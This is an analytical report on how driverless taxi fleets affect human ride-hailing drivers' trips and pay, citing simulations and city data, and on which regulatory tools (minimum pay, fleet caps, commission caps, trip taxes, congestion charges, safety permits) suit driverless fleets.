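Human drivers and driverless cars compete for the same riders, whether they share an app, as in Austin and Atlanta, or use separate ones. Driverless cars are most profitable when they are busy for long hours in dense areas, which leaves human drivers with rush hour, the outskirts and trips that start or end outside the driverless zone. Full-time drivers probably lose the most, because most of a full shift falls outside rush hour.

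Some drivers stop working when they have fewer paid minutes in each hour, so riders in the outskirts wait longer, even if driverless cars never go there. Under the square-root law, losing a quarter of the idle cars makes pickups about 15% longer, which adds 20 seconds to a 2.25-minute pickup and 45 seconds to a 5-minute one.

Driverless cars can also enlarge the market. More cars shorten waits and cheaper cars allow lower fares, so people take more trips, some of them with human drivers. But if driverless cars provide 20% of all trips, the total must grow by 25% for human drivers to keep as many trips as before. At the example city's elasticity of −1.5, that growth would require a 14% fall in the average full price. Waymo still charges more than Uber, so any growth so far must come from shorter waits or from people who like riding without a driver.

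### How easily drivers can leave

Suppose a platform in the example city adds 100 driverless cars to the 650 human-driven ones and treats all the cars equally. The fare stays at $9.75, drivers keep the full fare on their own trips, and riders still make 2,000 trips an hour. The elasticity of driver supply is the percentage by which the number of drivers changes when hourly earnings change by 1%.

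| Elasticity of driver supply | Drivers who leave | Hourly earnings | Pickup time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (nobody leaves) | 0 | $26.00 | 1.4 min |
| 1 | 48 | $27.78 | 1.6 min |
| 4 | 79 | $29.05 | 1.9 min |
| Unlimited | 100 | $30.00 | 2.3 min |

If no drivers leave, their hourly earnings fall by 13% and riders get much quicker pickups. If drivers can all find other work at $30 an hour, 100 leave, the rest earn as much as before, and riders notice no difference. In theory, the drivers who leave lose nothing either, but someone still paying off a car bought for the job may find it harder to switch jobs. Steady hourly pay is therefore weak evidence that driverless cars have not hurt drivers.

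Market growth also depends on whether drivers stay. In the first row, the shorter wait would attract about 5% more trips, which would bring earnings back up to about $27.40. In the last row, waits don't change, so the market doesn't grow unless fares fall.

### Sending the driverless car first

A platform that owns driverless cars would rather send one of them than a human driver, because it has already paid for the cars and keeps the whole fare from their trips.

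If priority keeps the 100 driverless cars constantly busy and pickups stay as short as before, each car completes about 3.5 trips an hour instead of 3.1. Drivers are then left with about 1,650 trips, enough to pay $30 an hour to only 537 of them. The platform has lost 113 drivers after adding 100 driverless cars, and the remaining 637 cars can complete at most about 1,980 trips an hour, fewer than riders want. Priority also sometimes means sending a car that isn't the nearest, which makes the shortage worse.

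Gao (2024) proves a more general version of this result in *On the Societal Impact of Human-Technology Interaction*, a dissertation that includes joint research with Francisco Castro and Sébastien Martin. In the model, drivers receive a fixed share of their fares and join or leave until they earn what they could elsewhere. When the platform has few driverless cars, it gives them full priority, and drivers leave faster than the cars arrive. At some point losing more drivers becomes too expensive, so the platform relaxes the priority just enough for each new car to replace one driver. Service improves only after all the drivers have left.

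The best policy reverses if drivers receive a small enough share of the fare. Few people then want to drive, and the platform makes a large profit on each trip they provide. It therefore sends human drivers first, and service improves as it adds driverless cars. Gao thinks this is unlikely, because a platform that paid drivers so little would already have poor service.

A platform could also prevent the shortage by paying drivers more. In the example city, raising their pay from $9.75 to $9.99 a trip would keep 550 of them working, enough to restore the fleet to 650 cars. The raise would cost about $390 an hour, less than a fifth of what the driverless cars would earn above their own costs. Gao's model fixes drivers' share of the fare, which rules out this option, so it probably overstates how much service a sensible platform would sacrifice.

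In some models, the platform sets drivers' pay. Castro and Frazelle (2024), in *Getting Out of Your Own Way*, study how a platform with its own driverless cars chooses a wage for drivers. According to a summary in *Beyond Automation*, by Shen, Liang and colleagues, higher wages can leave drivers with fewer rides because the platform responds by running more driverless cars. Ao, Gao and colleagues (2021), in *Regulating Transportation Network Companies with a Mixture of Autonomous Vehicles*, let the platform choose pay, fleet size and fares in each area, and examine how the results differ between drivers and riders and across parts of a city.

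The outcome also depends on who owns the cars. Gao reports that Freund and colleagues found almost the opposite problem when a platform gets driverless cars from outside suppliers. The platform may underuse those cars to keep its drivers, which makes supplying the cars less attractive. A contract that promises to give the cars priority can solve this. Gao also cites Benjaafar and colleagues, who found that a mixed fleet doesn't necessarily harm drivers.

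A later chapter of the dissertation covers when a company should combine its own cars with independent drivers. If the company treats them equally, a mixture is never the most profitable choice. If it gives its own cars priority, a mixture can be worthwhile even when those cars cost more per hour, because they stay busier. The company tends to favour its own cars when there are too many drivers and may favour drivers when there are too few. Drivers are therefore most at risk in cities where they already spend a lot of time waiting.

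Some models can't show drivers leaving. *Traffic Equilibrium in Mixed-Autonomy Network with Capped Customer Waiting* (Hou, Wang and colleagues, 2025) takes each company's total number of cars as given and limits the share that can be driverless. This is reasonable for studying traffic, but it rules out by assumption the loss of service that concerns Gao.

### A simulation of New York

Gao, Castro and Martin tested their theory in a simulation based on 1.09 million Uber, Lyft and Via rides taken in New York between 11 a.m. and 1 p.m. on working days in January 2020. Simulated riders chose between a driverless car, a human driver and not travelling, based on the fare and the wait. The platform couldn't assign cars as it liked, but it could make driverless rides cheaper, especially for trips that ended in Manhattan, where it wanted to keep those cars. Drivers received 75% of the fare and needed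 to earn $33 an hour.

UCLA Anderson Review's *Uber’s Conundrum* describes another version of the same research, with noticeably different results.

| | Dissertation | Version in UCLA Anderson Review |
|---|---|---|
| Drivers at the start | 14,000 | 13,000 |
| Driverless cars added | 8,000 | 9,000 |
| Drivers at the end | Almost none | None |
| Requests served | From 90% to 69% | From 93% to 84% |
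| Extra wait in Times Square | 0.6 min | About 1 min |
| Extra wait in the worst-hit areas | Up to 3 min | 20 min on average in some suburbs |

The simulation assumes that nobody waits longer than 20 minutes, so the average wait could rise by 20 minutes only if waits started near zero and almost everyone then reached the limit. The figure probably means that riders in those suburbs could hardly get a car, and a different limit would have produced a different figure.

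In both versions, outlying areas lose more service. In the dissertation, the share of requests served fell from 99% to about 91% in Times Square but from 89% to 57% in Central Harlem. Being close to a busy area helped. Alphabet City had less than half as many requests per square kilometre as the northern Upper East Side but lost less service, because cars from Midtown could reach it quickly.

Much of the decline comes from the city having fewer cars, 43% fewer in the dissertation and 31% fewer in the other version. Gao set the number of driverless cars instead of letting the platform choose it, and left out the cost of buying them. A platform that had replaced nearly all its drivers and still turned away 30% of requests might well buy more cars.

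The results also depend on how much drivers cost. When drivers received 60% of the fare instead of 75%, the share of requests served fell by 10 percentage points instead of 22. When drivers received 50%, the share served rose by 18 points, though from only 47%. Service also improved slightly when riders disliked driverless cars enough to need a discount of $60 per hour of travel, or when running the cars cost $60 an hour.

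The most important assumption is probably that every driver needs exactly $33 an hour, which corresponds to the last row of the elasticity table. Real drivers have different alternatives, and some would keep working for $28, so hourly pay would fall further than in the simulation, but service would fall less.

Lyft has backed a more hopeful account. The Eno Center for Transportation's *Shared Roadways Platforms and Benefits Integrating Autonomous Travel Choices* (2026), the summary of Truslow and Higgins's study, argues that a network with both human drivers and driverless cars serves riders best. Besides covering peak demand, drivers can go where companies have not mapped the streets, help passengers and keep the service running when driverless cars fail. These are real advantages, but they depend on drivers staying, and many will find other work if the app pays them only for rush hours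 and breakdowns.

The boundary of the driverless zone is a business decision. *Planning and operation of ride-hailing networks* models a platform that chooses which areas driverless cars serve and uses human drivers for trips outside those areas. Expanding the zone lets driverless cars compete for more trips, but it also reduces the work that keeps human drivers available to riders outside the zone.

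### What has happened to drivers' trips and pay

Trips per hour have fallen faster for human drivers in American cities with driverless taxis than for drivers nationwide. Gridwise Analytics (2026), which collects data from drivers, compared Atlanta, Austin, Los Angeles, Phoenix and San Francisco with the country as a whole. The decline was 5.3% in the five cities and 2.6% nationwide, and it reached almost 10% in Los Angeles. Hourly pay before tips rose by about 2% nationwide but fell in Los Angeles, Phoenix and San Francisco.

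Longer waits between rides explain only a small part of the difference between the drop in trips per hour in the five cities and the drop nationwide. According to the news site Quartz, the same research found that the share of drivers' time spent carrying passengers fell by 2.5% in the five cities and 2.1% nationwide. Since trips per hour equal that share divided by the average ride time, the average ride must have taken about 3% longer in the five cities and hardly changed nationwide. Driverless cars may have taken the short trips downtown, or traffic may have slowed. Longer rides would also help explain why pay per trip rose in most of these cities.

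Gridwise says it cannot attribute the changes to driverless taxis. The five cities differ from the rest of the country in many ways, and companies chose them partly because they were good markets. A better test would compare each city with similar ones, as Cairncross and colleagues did for Vancouver.

However, Gridwise's later *Robotaxis are active in more cities than ever* finds that between the second quarters of 2024 and 2026, the platforms' median commission, as a share of the fare, fell by 17.6% in the same five cities and rose by 6.9% elsewhere. Bonuses in the five cities rose from $0.50 to $1.43 a trip, while other incentive payments fell from $0.41 to $0.18.

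San Francisco changed the most. The median commission there fell from $3.10 to $1.64 a trip while the median fare stayed at $16.95, and drivers earned 16% more per quarter. The smaller commission could account for about 10 percentage points of that increase. Some of the rest may be because people who drove only a few hours a week stopped, which would raise average earnings.

Lower commissions would be expected if Uber and Lyft were paying to keep drivers, or if competition from Waymo prevented them from raising fares. But the commission rate fell by only 3.3% in Los Angeles, which has many Waymo cars and the same state laws as San Francisco. Those cars are spread over a much larger area, so competition may be weaker there. Something else may also have changed in San Francisco.

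In Los Angeles, drivers have been working less and earning less overall since Waymo arrived, according to Gridwise data reported by Tidmarsh (2026) in *Waymo may be reshaping the economics for LA Uber and Lyft drivers*. Total pay and hours should fall together if drivers can leave easily. But Waymo may not be the only cause. A USC Schaeffer Center survey of 1,280 county residents in spring 2026 found that only a small minority used driverless taxis, and that people in the entertainment industry were under financial strain. People short of money probably take fewer rides of any kind.

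Drivers describe much larger losses. Some in Austin reported earning 30–40% less than a year before, according to The Rideshare Guy's *New Data Shows AVs Are Cutting Into Rideshare Driver Pay*, although Gridwise's data for the city showed only a small decline. In Atlanta, a drivers' union blames Waymo for lower pay, according to Landymore's (2026) *Uber Drivers Say Waymo Robotaxis Are Driving Down Their Pay*. People who have lost a lot are more likely to talk to a reporter, so their accounts don't show what happened to the average driver. But average pay can fall only slightly even when drivers who worked long days downtown lose a lot.

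Evidence from Wuhan supports a causal interpretation better than any of the American comparisons. Researchers there used more than 200,000 daily observations of taxi drivers and their incomes to estimate the short-run effect of Baidu's Apollo Go. Using difference-in-differences, they compared changes in income between drivers who were more and less affected, and found that the service reduced average daily income by 10.9%. The estimate is reliable if both groups' incomes would have changed in the same way without Apollo Go.

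The size of the effect is plausible for taxi drivers, who can't change jobs as quickly as people who drive for an app in their spare time. Over a longer period, more taxi drivers would probably leave and the incomes of those who stayed would partly recover. If Apollo Go caused the loss, taxi incomes should have risen while the service was suspended in 2026.

### Does the market grow?

Having more cars available seems to attract more riders. When Lyft's pay guarantee led drivers to work longer hours, Li and colleagues found that people opened the app more often and completed more of the rides they requested. Because the extra hours came from a change in drivers' pay, this is better evidence than a comparison of busy and quiet places. The finding concerns human drivers, but riders who want a quick pickup should respond in much the same way to extra driverless cars. This requires the total number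 of cars to rise, which won't happen if a human driver leaves for each driverless car added.

Shen and colleagues have the strongest evidence on driverless rides themselves. They studied customers of a large Asian ride-hailing platform who were willing to accept either a driverless car or an ordinary one, and the kind they got depended on what was available at that moment. After their first driverless ride, customers took 23.2% more rides a week on the platform than the comparison group. Their ordinary rides on requests without a driverless option also rose by 10.2%.

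The increase in ordinary rides benefited the platform's drivers, but some of it came at the expense of drivers elsewhere. Many customers also used other apps, and they moved some of their rides to this platform in areas with driverless cars but used it less in areas without them. Customers who used only this platform also took more rides where driverless cars were available, which Shen and colleagues interpret as suggestive evidence that the whole market grew.

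Chance decides which car answers each request, but people who make more requests are more likely to get a driverless car at least once. If one request in five gets a driverless car, the chance of riding in one is 20% for someone who makes a single request and 89% for someone who makes ten. The comparison therefore has to allow for people whose travel was already increasing, because they would be more likely to try a driverless car. Some of the difference could also come from customers who hoped for a driverless car, didn't get one and used the app less afterwards.

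Even if the 23.2% is accurate for these customers, it doesn't apply to a whole city, because they had all agreed to ride without a driver and many people wouldn't. The excitement of a first ride may also wear off. The result still suggests that not every driverless trip replaces a trip with a human driver.

In YipitData's panel of American riders, people who started using Waymo's own app took 11% more rides in total, while Uber customers in the same cities who never used Waymo took about 12% fewer. This comparison doesn't establish that Waymo caused any of the difference, because its new users had taken 72% more Uber rides than the others to begin with. YipitData points out that later users may behave differently. Someone who rarely takes a taxi could add more new trips than these frequent riders did, or could use Waymo only to replace their few Uber rides.

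## Which regulatory tools fit driverless fleets

Cities have regulated ride-hailing largely because of its effects on drivers' pay and on traffic. Driverless fleets have no drivers to pay, but their cars still take up road space, and the company that owns them may face little competition. *Implications of ride-sourcing and self-driving vehicles on the need for regulation* (Aarhaug and Olsen, 2018) describes how apps had already changed the reasons for regulation in a similar way. Someone hailing a taxi on the street faces a temporary monopoly, because turning down the first car means waiting for another at an unknown price. Someone using an app can compare prices before booking, so regulators have less reason to protect individual riders and more reason to worry about market power and the use of city streets.

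### Minimum pay for drivers

In December 2018, New York became the first American city to set minimum pay for ride-hailing drivers. Its formula adds a rate per mile to a rate per minute, then divides the total by the share of working time that the company's drivers spend carrying passengers. A company with many idle drivers therefore had to pay more per trip. A 30-minute, 7.5-mile ride paid the driver $23, compared with about $13 without the division. The city expected drivers to earn at least $27.86 an hour before expenses.

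In *Regulating TNCs*, Li and colleagues modelled a single platform in Manhattan and found that a minimum wage that raised pay from $22.60 to $27.86 an hour increased the number of drivers by 23% and the number of rides by almost 25%. In a competitive labour market, a minimum wage leads employers to hire fewer people. Pickups in the model took 4.5 minutes instead of 5, and the platform's profit fell by about a tenth.

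The reason is the platform's power over pay. Suppose 600 people drive for $28 an hour and the platform has to offer $29 to attract 25 more. It must also give the existing 600 a raise, which costs $600 an hour, or $24 for each new driver. Each new driver therefore adds $53 an hour to the platform's costs, so it hires too few. If the city sets a floor of $29, the platform has to pay the existing drivers that much anyway, and each new driver adds only $29. In the Manhattan model, this effect lasted until the floor reached $36.30 an hour. Above that, the platform turned drivers away, and at $39 it made no profit.

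The model probably exaggerates the gain in rides. To match the Manhattan data, Li and colleagues had to assume that riders would pay $3.20 to avoid a minute of waiting, or $192 an hour, which makes extra drivers unusually valuable. These results also leave out competition between platforms, and a platform that competes for drivers has less power to hold down drivers' pay.

*Regulating Ride-Sourcing Markets* (Ghasemi, de Ruijter and colleagues, 2025) simulated two competing platforms in Amsterdam with 2,000 possible riders and 200 possible drivers, who could each earn €12 an hour elsewhere.

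| Minimum pay per hour | Fare per km | Average wait |
|---|---|---|
| None | €1.40 | 3.5 min |
| €9.60 | €1.20 | 4.4 min |
| €12.00 | €1.20 | 2.4 min |
| €14.40 | €1.60 | 2.0 min |

The €12 floor attracted more drivers and gave riders lower fares and shorter waits, much as in Manhattan. Only the highest floor clearly raised drivers' hourly income, but it also raised fares so much that ridership fell to its lowest level. Platforms can also respond by locking some drivers out of the app on certain days, as Uber and Lyft did in New York. In the simulation, lockouts raised the income of the drivers who remained, but fewer people had work and riders got worse service.

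None of the benefits carries over to a driverless fleet. A company with 600 driverless cars can add 25 more at $12 an hour without paying more for the first 600, so it has no reason to limit its fleet to keep the price of cars down. A rule that made each car more expensive would leave riders with fewer cars and higher fares.

Li and colleagues adapt their model to driverless cars by replacing the driver's wage with a fixed cost per car. They conclude that a driverless company would match the platform's profit only if each car cost less than $55,000 a year, the cost of a driver and car for 2,000 hours. That threshold is too strict because a driverless car can work much longer hours. A car in the example city costs about $58,400 a year but is in service for nearly 4,900 hours, so it costs about $12 an hour.

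Minimum pay still matters in a mixed fleet because the platform keeps its power over the remaining drivers. But a higher minimum also gives the platform a stronger reason to replace them. If drivers cost $36 an hour instead of $30, a driverless car in the example city becomes cheaper than a driver at 3.6 hours of use a day instead of 4.4. The platform would still have reason to keep drivers who work only the two-hour peak, but it would save money by replacing those who work four hours a day.

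### Limits on the number of cars

New York froze the number of ride-hailing cars in 2018. About 120,000 licences were in use when it later extended the limit, according to Urbanism Next's *NYC extends cap on Uber, for-hire vehicles and adds a ‘cruising cap’*. China took a less direct approach. *Regulating On-Demand Ride Services* (Shen, 2021) describes how its 2017 rules held down the number of drivers by setting conditions for them and their cars.

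In the Manhattan model, a limit lowered drivers' pay, although supporters of New York's limit said it would protect drivers as well as reduce traffic. A platform allowed fewer drivers needs only those willing to work for the least, so it cuts pay. Pickups also take longer, and riders leave faster than drivers do. Scarcity benefits the owners of traditional taxi licences, who may be drivers, but on a ride-hailing platform it benefits the company.

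The company also benefits from a limit if the cars are driverless. Without a limit, a monopolist in the example city would run about 109 cars, and two competing companies would run about 320 between them. A limit of 200 would make no difference to the monopolist. But if two companies had 100 cars each, their fares would rise from $6.24 to about $9, and each would earn about $990 an hour instead of $610. The limit would reduce traffic mainly by undoing the effects of competition. A city could recover some of the extra profit by auctioning the licences, but riders would still pay more.

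If a city does limit cars, how it divides them among companies can affect competition. Chen and Geroliminis (2026), in *Strategic Dispatching Equilibrium under Competition in Multi-Regional Ride-Hailing Markets*, modelled two companies that share a fixed total of cars and decide how many to send to a city centre and an outer area. The smaller company avoided the centre until it had 7.6% of the cars under a limit of 500, 13.7% under a limit of 300 and 22.9% under a limit of 200, or about 38 to 46 cars. A newcomer therefore seems to need a minimum number of cars to compete in the centre, and a tighter limit makes that number a larger share of the total.

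Chen and Geroliminis also found that the companies served the most riders when their fleets were about equal in size. Their formula for riders' choices may partly explain this result, because it assumes that a second company attracts riders even if it is no cheaper or quicker than the first. Their model holds fares and traffic speeds fixed, so it can't show whether a limit reduces congestion or raises fares.

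A limit on the number of cars is imprecise even as a way to reduce congestion, because it applies equally at four in the morning and at rush hour. A company with a limited number of cars will also want to use them where riders pay most, which is often where traffic is worst.

### Rules on fares and commissions

Apps that show the fare before booking remove the main reason for fixing taxi fares. *Regulating Robotaxis*, a 2026 article in the *Southern California Law Review*, proposes instead that fares be transparent and "rider-neutral", meaning that they do not depend on who the rider is.

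A neutral fare keeps a company from using personal data to charge each rider as much as possible, but a monopolist can still charge everyone too much. If one rider would pay $12, another would pay $5 and a trip costs $3.37, the company's best single fare is $12, and the second rider doesn't travel. With personal fares, both would travel, but neither would gain anything. The rule therefore mostly affects who gets the benefit of a ride, and it works best where competition already keeps fares low.

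A cap on the platform's commission deals with market power more directly. If the platform may keep at most $2 per trip after paying the driver, it can earn more only by providing more trips, so it has a reason to lower fares and shorten waits. Zha and co-authors showed that such a cap can produce the best outcome available without a subsidy. Vignon and colleagues extended the result in 2023 to a market in which an app competes with street taxis. The result depends on drivers being readily available at the going rate of pay.

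Hall explains that the cap has to be in dollars because a platform limited to a percentage can still gain by raising fares. If it may keep 20%, it gets $2 from a $10 fare and $3 from a $15 fare. The cap also has to cover booking fees and anything else the platform keeps, or the company will rename part of its commission. *Pareto-efficient solutions and regulations of congested ride-sourcing markets* also favours commission caps and minimum service standards over limits on fleet size and rules on pay, provided that drivers are similar and congestion is mild.

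A company that owns both the cars and the app pays no driver, so regulators have no commission to cap. They could instead cap profit per trip after the cost of the cars, as in Vignon and colleagues' model of a street-taxi company that owns its cars. If a driverless monopolist in the example city could keep at most 50 cents of profit per trip, it would charge about $4.69 and serve 1,290 trips an hour, instead of charging $14.89 and serving 260. It would still make a profit of about $645 an hour.

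The cap is hard to apply because the regulator has to know what the cars cost. A platform's payments to independent drivers are easy to check, but Waymo's costs include software it develops itself and research that serves every city. If the company convinced the regulator that a car-hour cost $18 when it really cost $12, it could keep about $2 more per trip, four times the profit the cap allows.

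A city could avoid having to audit the company's costs by capping the full price, which is the fare plus the value of the average wait. If the cap were $5.15 and each minute of waiting counted as 50 cents, the company could charge $4.15 with a two-minute pickup or $3.65 with a three-minute one. It would choose the combination that cost it least, and if it ran too few cars, the longer waits would lower the fare it could charge. The city would still have to set the cap, and would have to lower it as cars became cheaper.

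Regulators could also keep the commission cap and apply it to platforms that rent cars from competing owners. Payments to the owners would replace drivers' pay. In a mixed fleet, the cap should be the same for every ride. Vignon and colleagues show that a company with two services will favour whichever has the higher cap, even if the other would serve riders at lower cost.

### Taxes on trips

A tax per trip is easy to collect from a platform. Who pays it in the end depends on how readily the number of cars changes. Hall cites studies by Tarduno and Leccese that found riders pay most of the existing taxes, because drivers leave if their pay falls. Leccese also found that minority neighbourhoods pay a disproportionate share, since residents often have fewer alternatives.

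*Spatial Pricing in Ride-Sourcing Markets under a Congestion Charge* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2020) modeled San Francisco and found instead that the platform paid the largest share of the charge. A monopolist's modeled response to a tax depends heavily on how demand is assumed to change as fares rise, so the studies of actual taxes deserve more weight.

Who pays a per-trip tax on driverless rides should change over time. A company with a fixed fleet and plenty of willing riders charges the highest fare that fills its cars. If that is $20, a $1 tax doesn't make anyone willing to pay $21, so the company keeps the total at $20 and receives $19. Waymo would therefore probably pay most of a new tax at first. Later, once companies could adjust their fleets and competition had brought fares close to costs, riders would pay slightly more than the tax itself, because fewer trips would mean longer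 pickups and more idle time per trip. In the example city, a $1 tax would raise the full price of a break-even service by about $1.25.

San Francisco taxes fares at 3.25% for solo rides and 1.5% for shared ones, and Li and colleagues note that the tax also applies to driverless cars. The solo rate comes to 65 cents on a $20 fare, but would be only 13 cents on the $4.12 fare of the example city's break-even service. A percentage tax therefore collects less per ride as driverless rides get cheaper, even though cheaper rides add to traffic.

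In New York, drivers of private cars pay $9 a day to enter Manhattan's congestion zone, or $4.50 per trip if they drive in and out once. Passengers pay $1.50 per trip in ride-hailing cars and 75 cents in taxis. Hall reports that Ostrovsky and Yang object to these differences because all three types of vehicle cause similar congestion per mile. Private cars account for a third of the miles driven in the zone, so the highest charge doesn't apply to most of the traffic. When it deters some motorists, traffic moves faster, which attracts more taxi and ride-hailing trips.

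The gap is smaller if earlier taxes are included. Since 2019, ride-hailing passengers have also paid a state surcharge of $2.75 on solo trips in Manhattan south of 96th Street. A solo trip subject to both charges is taxed $4.25, almost as much as the $4.50 for a private car. But neither charge depends on how far the car drives in the zone.

The Metropolitan Transportation Authority, a state agency, set the lower rates so that each vehicle would bring in about $9 a day, assuming 12 trips for a taxi and six for a ride-hailing car. This method works poorly for driverless cars, because the fee for a car that gave 19 rides a day would be only 47 cents per ride, even though the car used the streets far more than a private car.

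A tax on ride-hailing alone should be lower if private motorists pay nothing for the congestion they cause, because the tax pushes some riders back into their own cars. In the example city, at a congestion cost of 50 cents per kilometre, the best tax is $2.81 a trip if none of the riders who leave would drive themselves, and 31 cents if all of them would.

Hall describes a model by Agrawal and Zhao in which a tax aimed at ride-hailing did more good than a general congestion charge that raised the same revenue, although the best possible congestion charge did better than both. The right rate for a ride-hailing tax depends on how many riders would otherwise drive, and that number is probably lower in central Manhattan than in a suburb.

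### Charges for entering, driving and cruising

*Mitigating traffic congestion induced by Transportation Network Companies* (Zhang and Nie, 2022) compares three ways to reduce ride-hailing traffic in central Chicago. The first is a fee on solo trips that start or end in the centre. The second is a charge on ride-hailing cars that enter the centre empty or with a single rider, and the third is a limit on the share of time they can spend there without passengers. In the model, one platform sets fares and drivers' pay, and travellers choose between public transport, a solo ride and a pooled ride. The number of private cars stays the same.

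The trip fee worked best. At $2, it reduced congestion about a third as much as the ideal fares would have, and more than twice as much as the entry charge. It did so mostly by moving people from solo to pooled rides, and wait times hardly changed. The shift to pooling may be weaker with driverless cars, because cheap solo rides make sharing less attractive.

The limit on empty time reduced total welfare and slowed traffic in the centre. To keep its cars full there, the platform cut fares, which attracted people who could have taken good public transport. With fewer empty cars, waits for trips from the centre rose from about 6 minutes to well over 10 under the strictest limit. Drivers lost almost 40% of their surplus. Private motorists gained from faster roads elsewhere, but not enough to offset the other losses.

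New York tried a similar rule in 2019. According to Urbanism Next, ride-hailing cars spent 41% of their time without passengers, and the city ordered companies to cut this to 36% within six months. Zhang and Nie report that the eventual limit was 31% and that a state judge later revoked the rule.

A limit like this would also favour large driverless companies over small ones. With the best number of idle cars, a driverless service in the example city with 2,000 trips an hour has empty cars about 25% of the time. A service with 500 trips an hour has longer pickups and needs more idle cars relative to its size, so its cars are empty about 35% of the time. The larger company would already meet a 31% limit, while the smaller one would have to make its riders wait longer.

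Parking idle cars deals with the same problem without shrinking the fleet. *On the inefficiency of ride-sourcing services towards urban congestion* (Beojone and Geroliminis, 2020) used taxi records from a large Chinese city to simulate ride-hailing traffic. Poor coordination between the companies' aims and the city's made travel times up to 37% longer, and parking cars that had no ride assigned reduced the increase to 7%. A company with driverless cars can send every idle car to park, whereas human drivers may prefer to cruise towards places where they expect a fare. The city would have to provide enough spaces, and a rule that counted parked cars as empty would discourage companies from parking them.

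The evidence on entry charges is mixed. In their San Francisco model, Li and colleagues found that charging cars to enter the centre reduced congestion at the lowest cost, while a trip tax was better for raising revenue. The entry charge also improved service outside the centre by keeping some idle cars there. Zhang and Nie think their results differ from earlier ones partly because their model allows pooling.

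Neither model includes a car that rarely has to leave the centre. A human driver goes home at night, but a driverless taxi with a depot in the centre could enter once and work there for days. Even for a car that entered every morning, a $9 entry charge would come to only 45 cents per ride at 20 rides a day. Moving depots into the centre to avoid the charge would also be a poor use of expensive land.

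A charge per mile that varies by place and time avoids these problems. It applies to empty miles, doesn't depend on how many rides a car gives in a day and costs nothing while the car is parked. Platforms already record where their cars are, and California already collects mileage from driverless companies. *Regulating Robotaxis* recommends such a tax alongside congestion pricing, arguing that a few fleets can follow complicated rules more easily than millions of motorists. If only driverless taxis pay, the rate should be below the full congestion cost, for the same reason as with a trip tax.

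### Safety permits

Fare rules, taxes and fleet limits are economic regulation. Safety permits are meant to protect passengers and other people on the road from cars that may not drive well enough, so a city that doesn't limit the number of taxis still has reason to require them. But permits also affect competition, because they determine which companies can operate, where and how soon.

California splits the regulation of driverless fleets between two agencies. The Department of Motor Vehicles decides whether a company's cars may drive on public roads without a person at the wheel, and under what conditions. The Public Utilities Commission decides whether the company may carry paying passengers. According to *Regulating Robotaxis*, driverless companies in the state must also carry more insurance than ordinary motorists and report more about crashes.

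Neither agency sets fares or a general limit on the number of cars, but safety decisions can have similar effects. In August 2023, after crashes in San Francisco, the Department of Motor Vehicles had Cruise halve its fleet there. Cruise was then Waymo's main rival. In October the department suspended Cruise's driverless permits, which left Waymo as the only company selling driverless rides in the city. The suspension may well have been right on safety grounds, but it also removed the competitor most able to hold down Waymo's fares.

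Arizona took a simpler approach, applying its existing ride-hailing rules to driverless taxis. New York State, by contrast, requires drivers to keep at least one hand on the wheel, and its programme for testing automated cars requires a licensed driver in the vehicle. These rules keep driverless taxis out of New York City, the country's best-known taxi market, even though the state sets no limit on their number. If the state changed the rules, companies would still have to deal with the city's separate licences for taxis and ride-hailing cars.

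In China, national rules leave much of the approval of driverless services to cities, which usually let a company move in stages from road tests to paid rides. Permits typically cover particular vehicles and areas, so a company needs further approval to expand, and a safety permit can also limit fleet size. Apollo Go's return in Wuhan also involves road tests before commercial rides.

In December 2023, China's transport ministry also issued trial staffing guidelines that allow fully driverless taxis to rely on remote safety staff in designated areas, if the city agrees and there is at least one worker for every three cars. If a worker cost $40 an hour, that ratio would add about $13 to the cost of each car-hour, more than the entire $12 that a car-hour costs in the example city. Chinese wages are lower, but the rule still requires far more staff per car than Waymo's ratio of one remote assistant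 for every 43 cars. A staffing rule that makes sense for a new system can remove most of the saving from automation if the regulator never relaxes it.

In the United States, federal safety law also limits how many cars Zoox can deploy. Zoox's car has no steering wheel, so it needs an exemption, which covers up to 2,500 cars a year. Waymo's converted cars have ordinary controls and don't face the same limit.

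The cost of a permit can also keep out small companies. In the example city, each of three competing companies earns $110 an hour, or about $535,000 a year if demand lasts for 13 hours and 20 minutes a day. If the permit and its reporting rules cost more than that each year, the third company would not enter the market, and fares would rise from $5.22 to $6.24. Much of the evidence that a car drives safely applies in more than one city, so regulators could reduce this cost by accepting each other's tests and asking for new evidence only about local conditions.

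### How much regulation?

Reck and Axhausen argued for light regulation. They compared the expected market for driverless taxis with the conditions for perfect competition. Riders would know the price in advance and could judge quality more easily than in a conventional taxi, so two traditional reasons for regulation would become less important. They concluded that taxi-style controls on entry and fares might do more harm than good, and suggested subsidies for pooled rides at busy times.

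Their analysis is less reassuring about market power, because they expected economies of scale to leave only a few large companies and make it hard for new ones to enter. They also cite a simulation by Boesch and co-authors in which how the market was organised mattered more than any other policy. The pooling subsidy could draw passengers from buses by making shared rides cheap. A road charge would make pooling cheaper compared with riding alone, without making either cheaper than today.

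*Regulating Robotaxis* argues that governments should do more to regulate driverless fleets, and should act before the companies become too powerful to regulate, as many cities failed to do with Uber. A rule for driverless fleets now affects a few companies and hardly any voters directly. Once most people rely on those fleets, a new charge would be much less popular.

The two sides agree that cities should not restrict entry. *Regulating Robotaxis* also proposes banning contracts that lock out competitors. Such a ban might cover Uber's agreement with Waymo, under which Waymo offered rides in Austin and Atlanta only through Uber's app. But the agreement may have encouraged Uber to invest in depots for Waymo's cars, so a time limit on exclusivity might be better than a complete ban.

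The article also recommends giving riders access to competing fleets in one place. This could help riders more than any rule on fares, because fleets would compete on price while pickups would be almost as quick as under a monopoly. Waymo's plan to leave Uber's app suggests that a large company won't always share voluntarily. A regulator that required sharing would also have to stop the shared app's owner from favouring its own cars or charging rivals a high commission.

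Another of its proposals, a fleet large enough for emergencies, would be expensive. Keeping 250 spare cars in the example city would cost $30,000 a day, or roughly $1 per ride. Agreements with human drivers or bus companies would probably be cheaper, as long as those services still existed.

Arnott's fear that tighter rules would quickly become outdated applies most to rules based on a forecast of costs or fleet size, such as a fare cap, and much less to open access, mileage reporting and a road charge based on measured congestion. Adopting these three measures early carries little risk, even if driverless taxis turn out to be less important than their makers expect. Caps on profit or the full price can wait until a company dominates a city, provided the city has collected the data needed to set them.

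| Tool | Problem it addresses | With human drivers | With driverless fleets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum driver pay | Platform's power over pay | Can raise both pay and the number of rides | No purpose without drivers; in a mixed fleet, speeds up their replacement |
| Limit on cars | Congestion | Can lower drivers' pay | Poor fit; can raise fares and protect existing companies |
| Fixed fares | Overcharging on the street | Useful for street hailing | Poor fit, because apps show the fare first |
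| Commission cap in dollars | Market power over riders | Good fit if drivers are readily available | Works if the platform rents cars; otherwise cap profit per trip or the full price |
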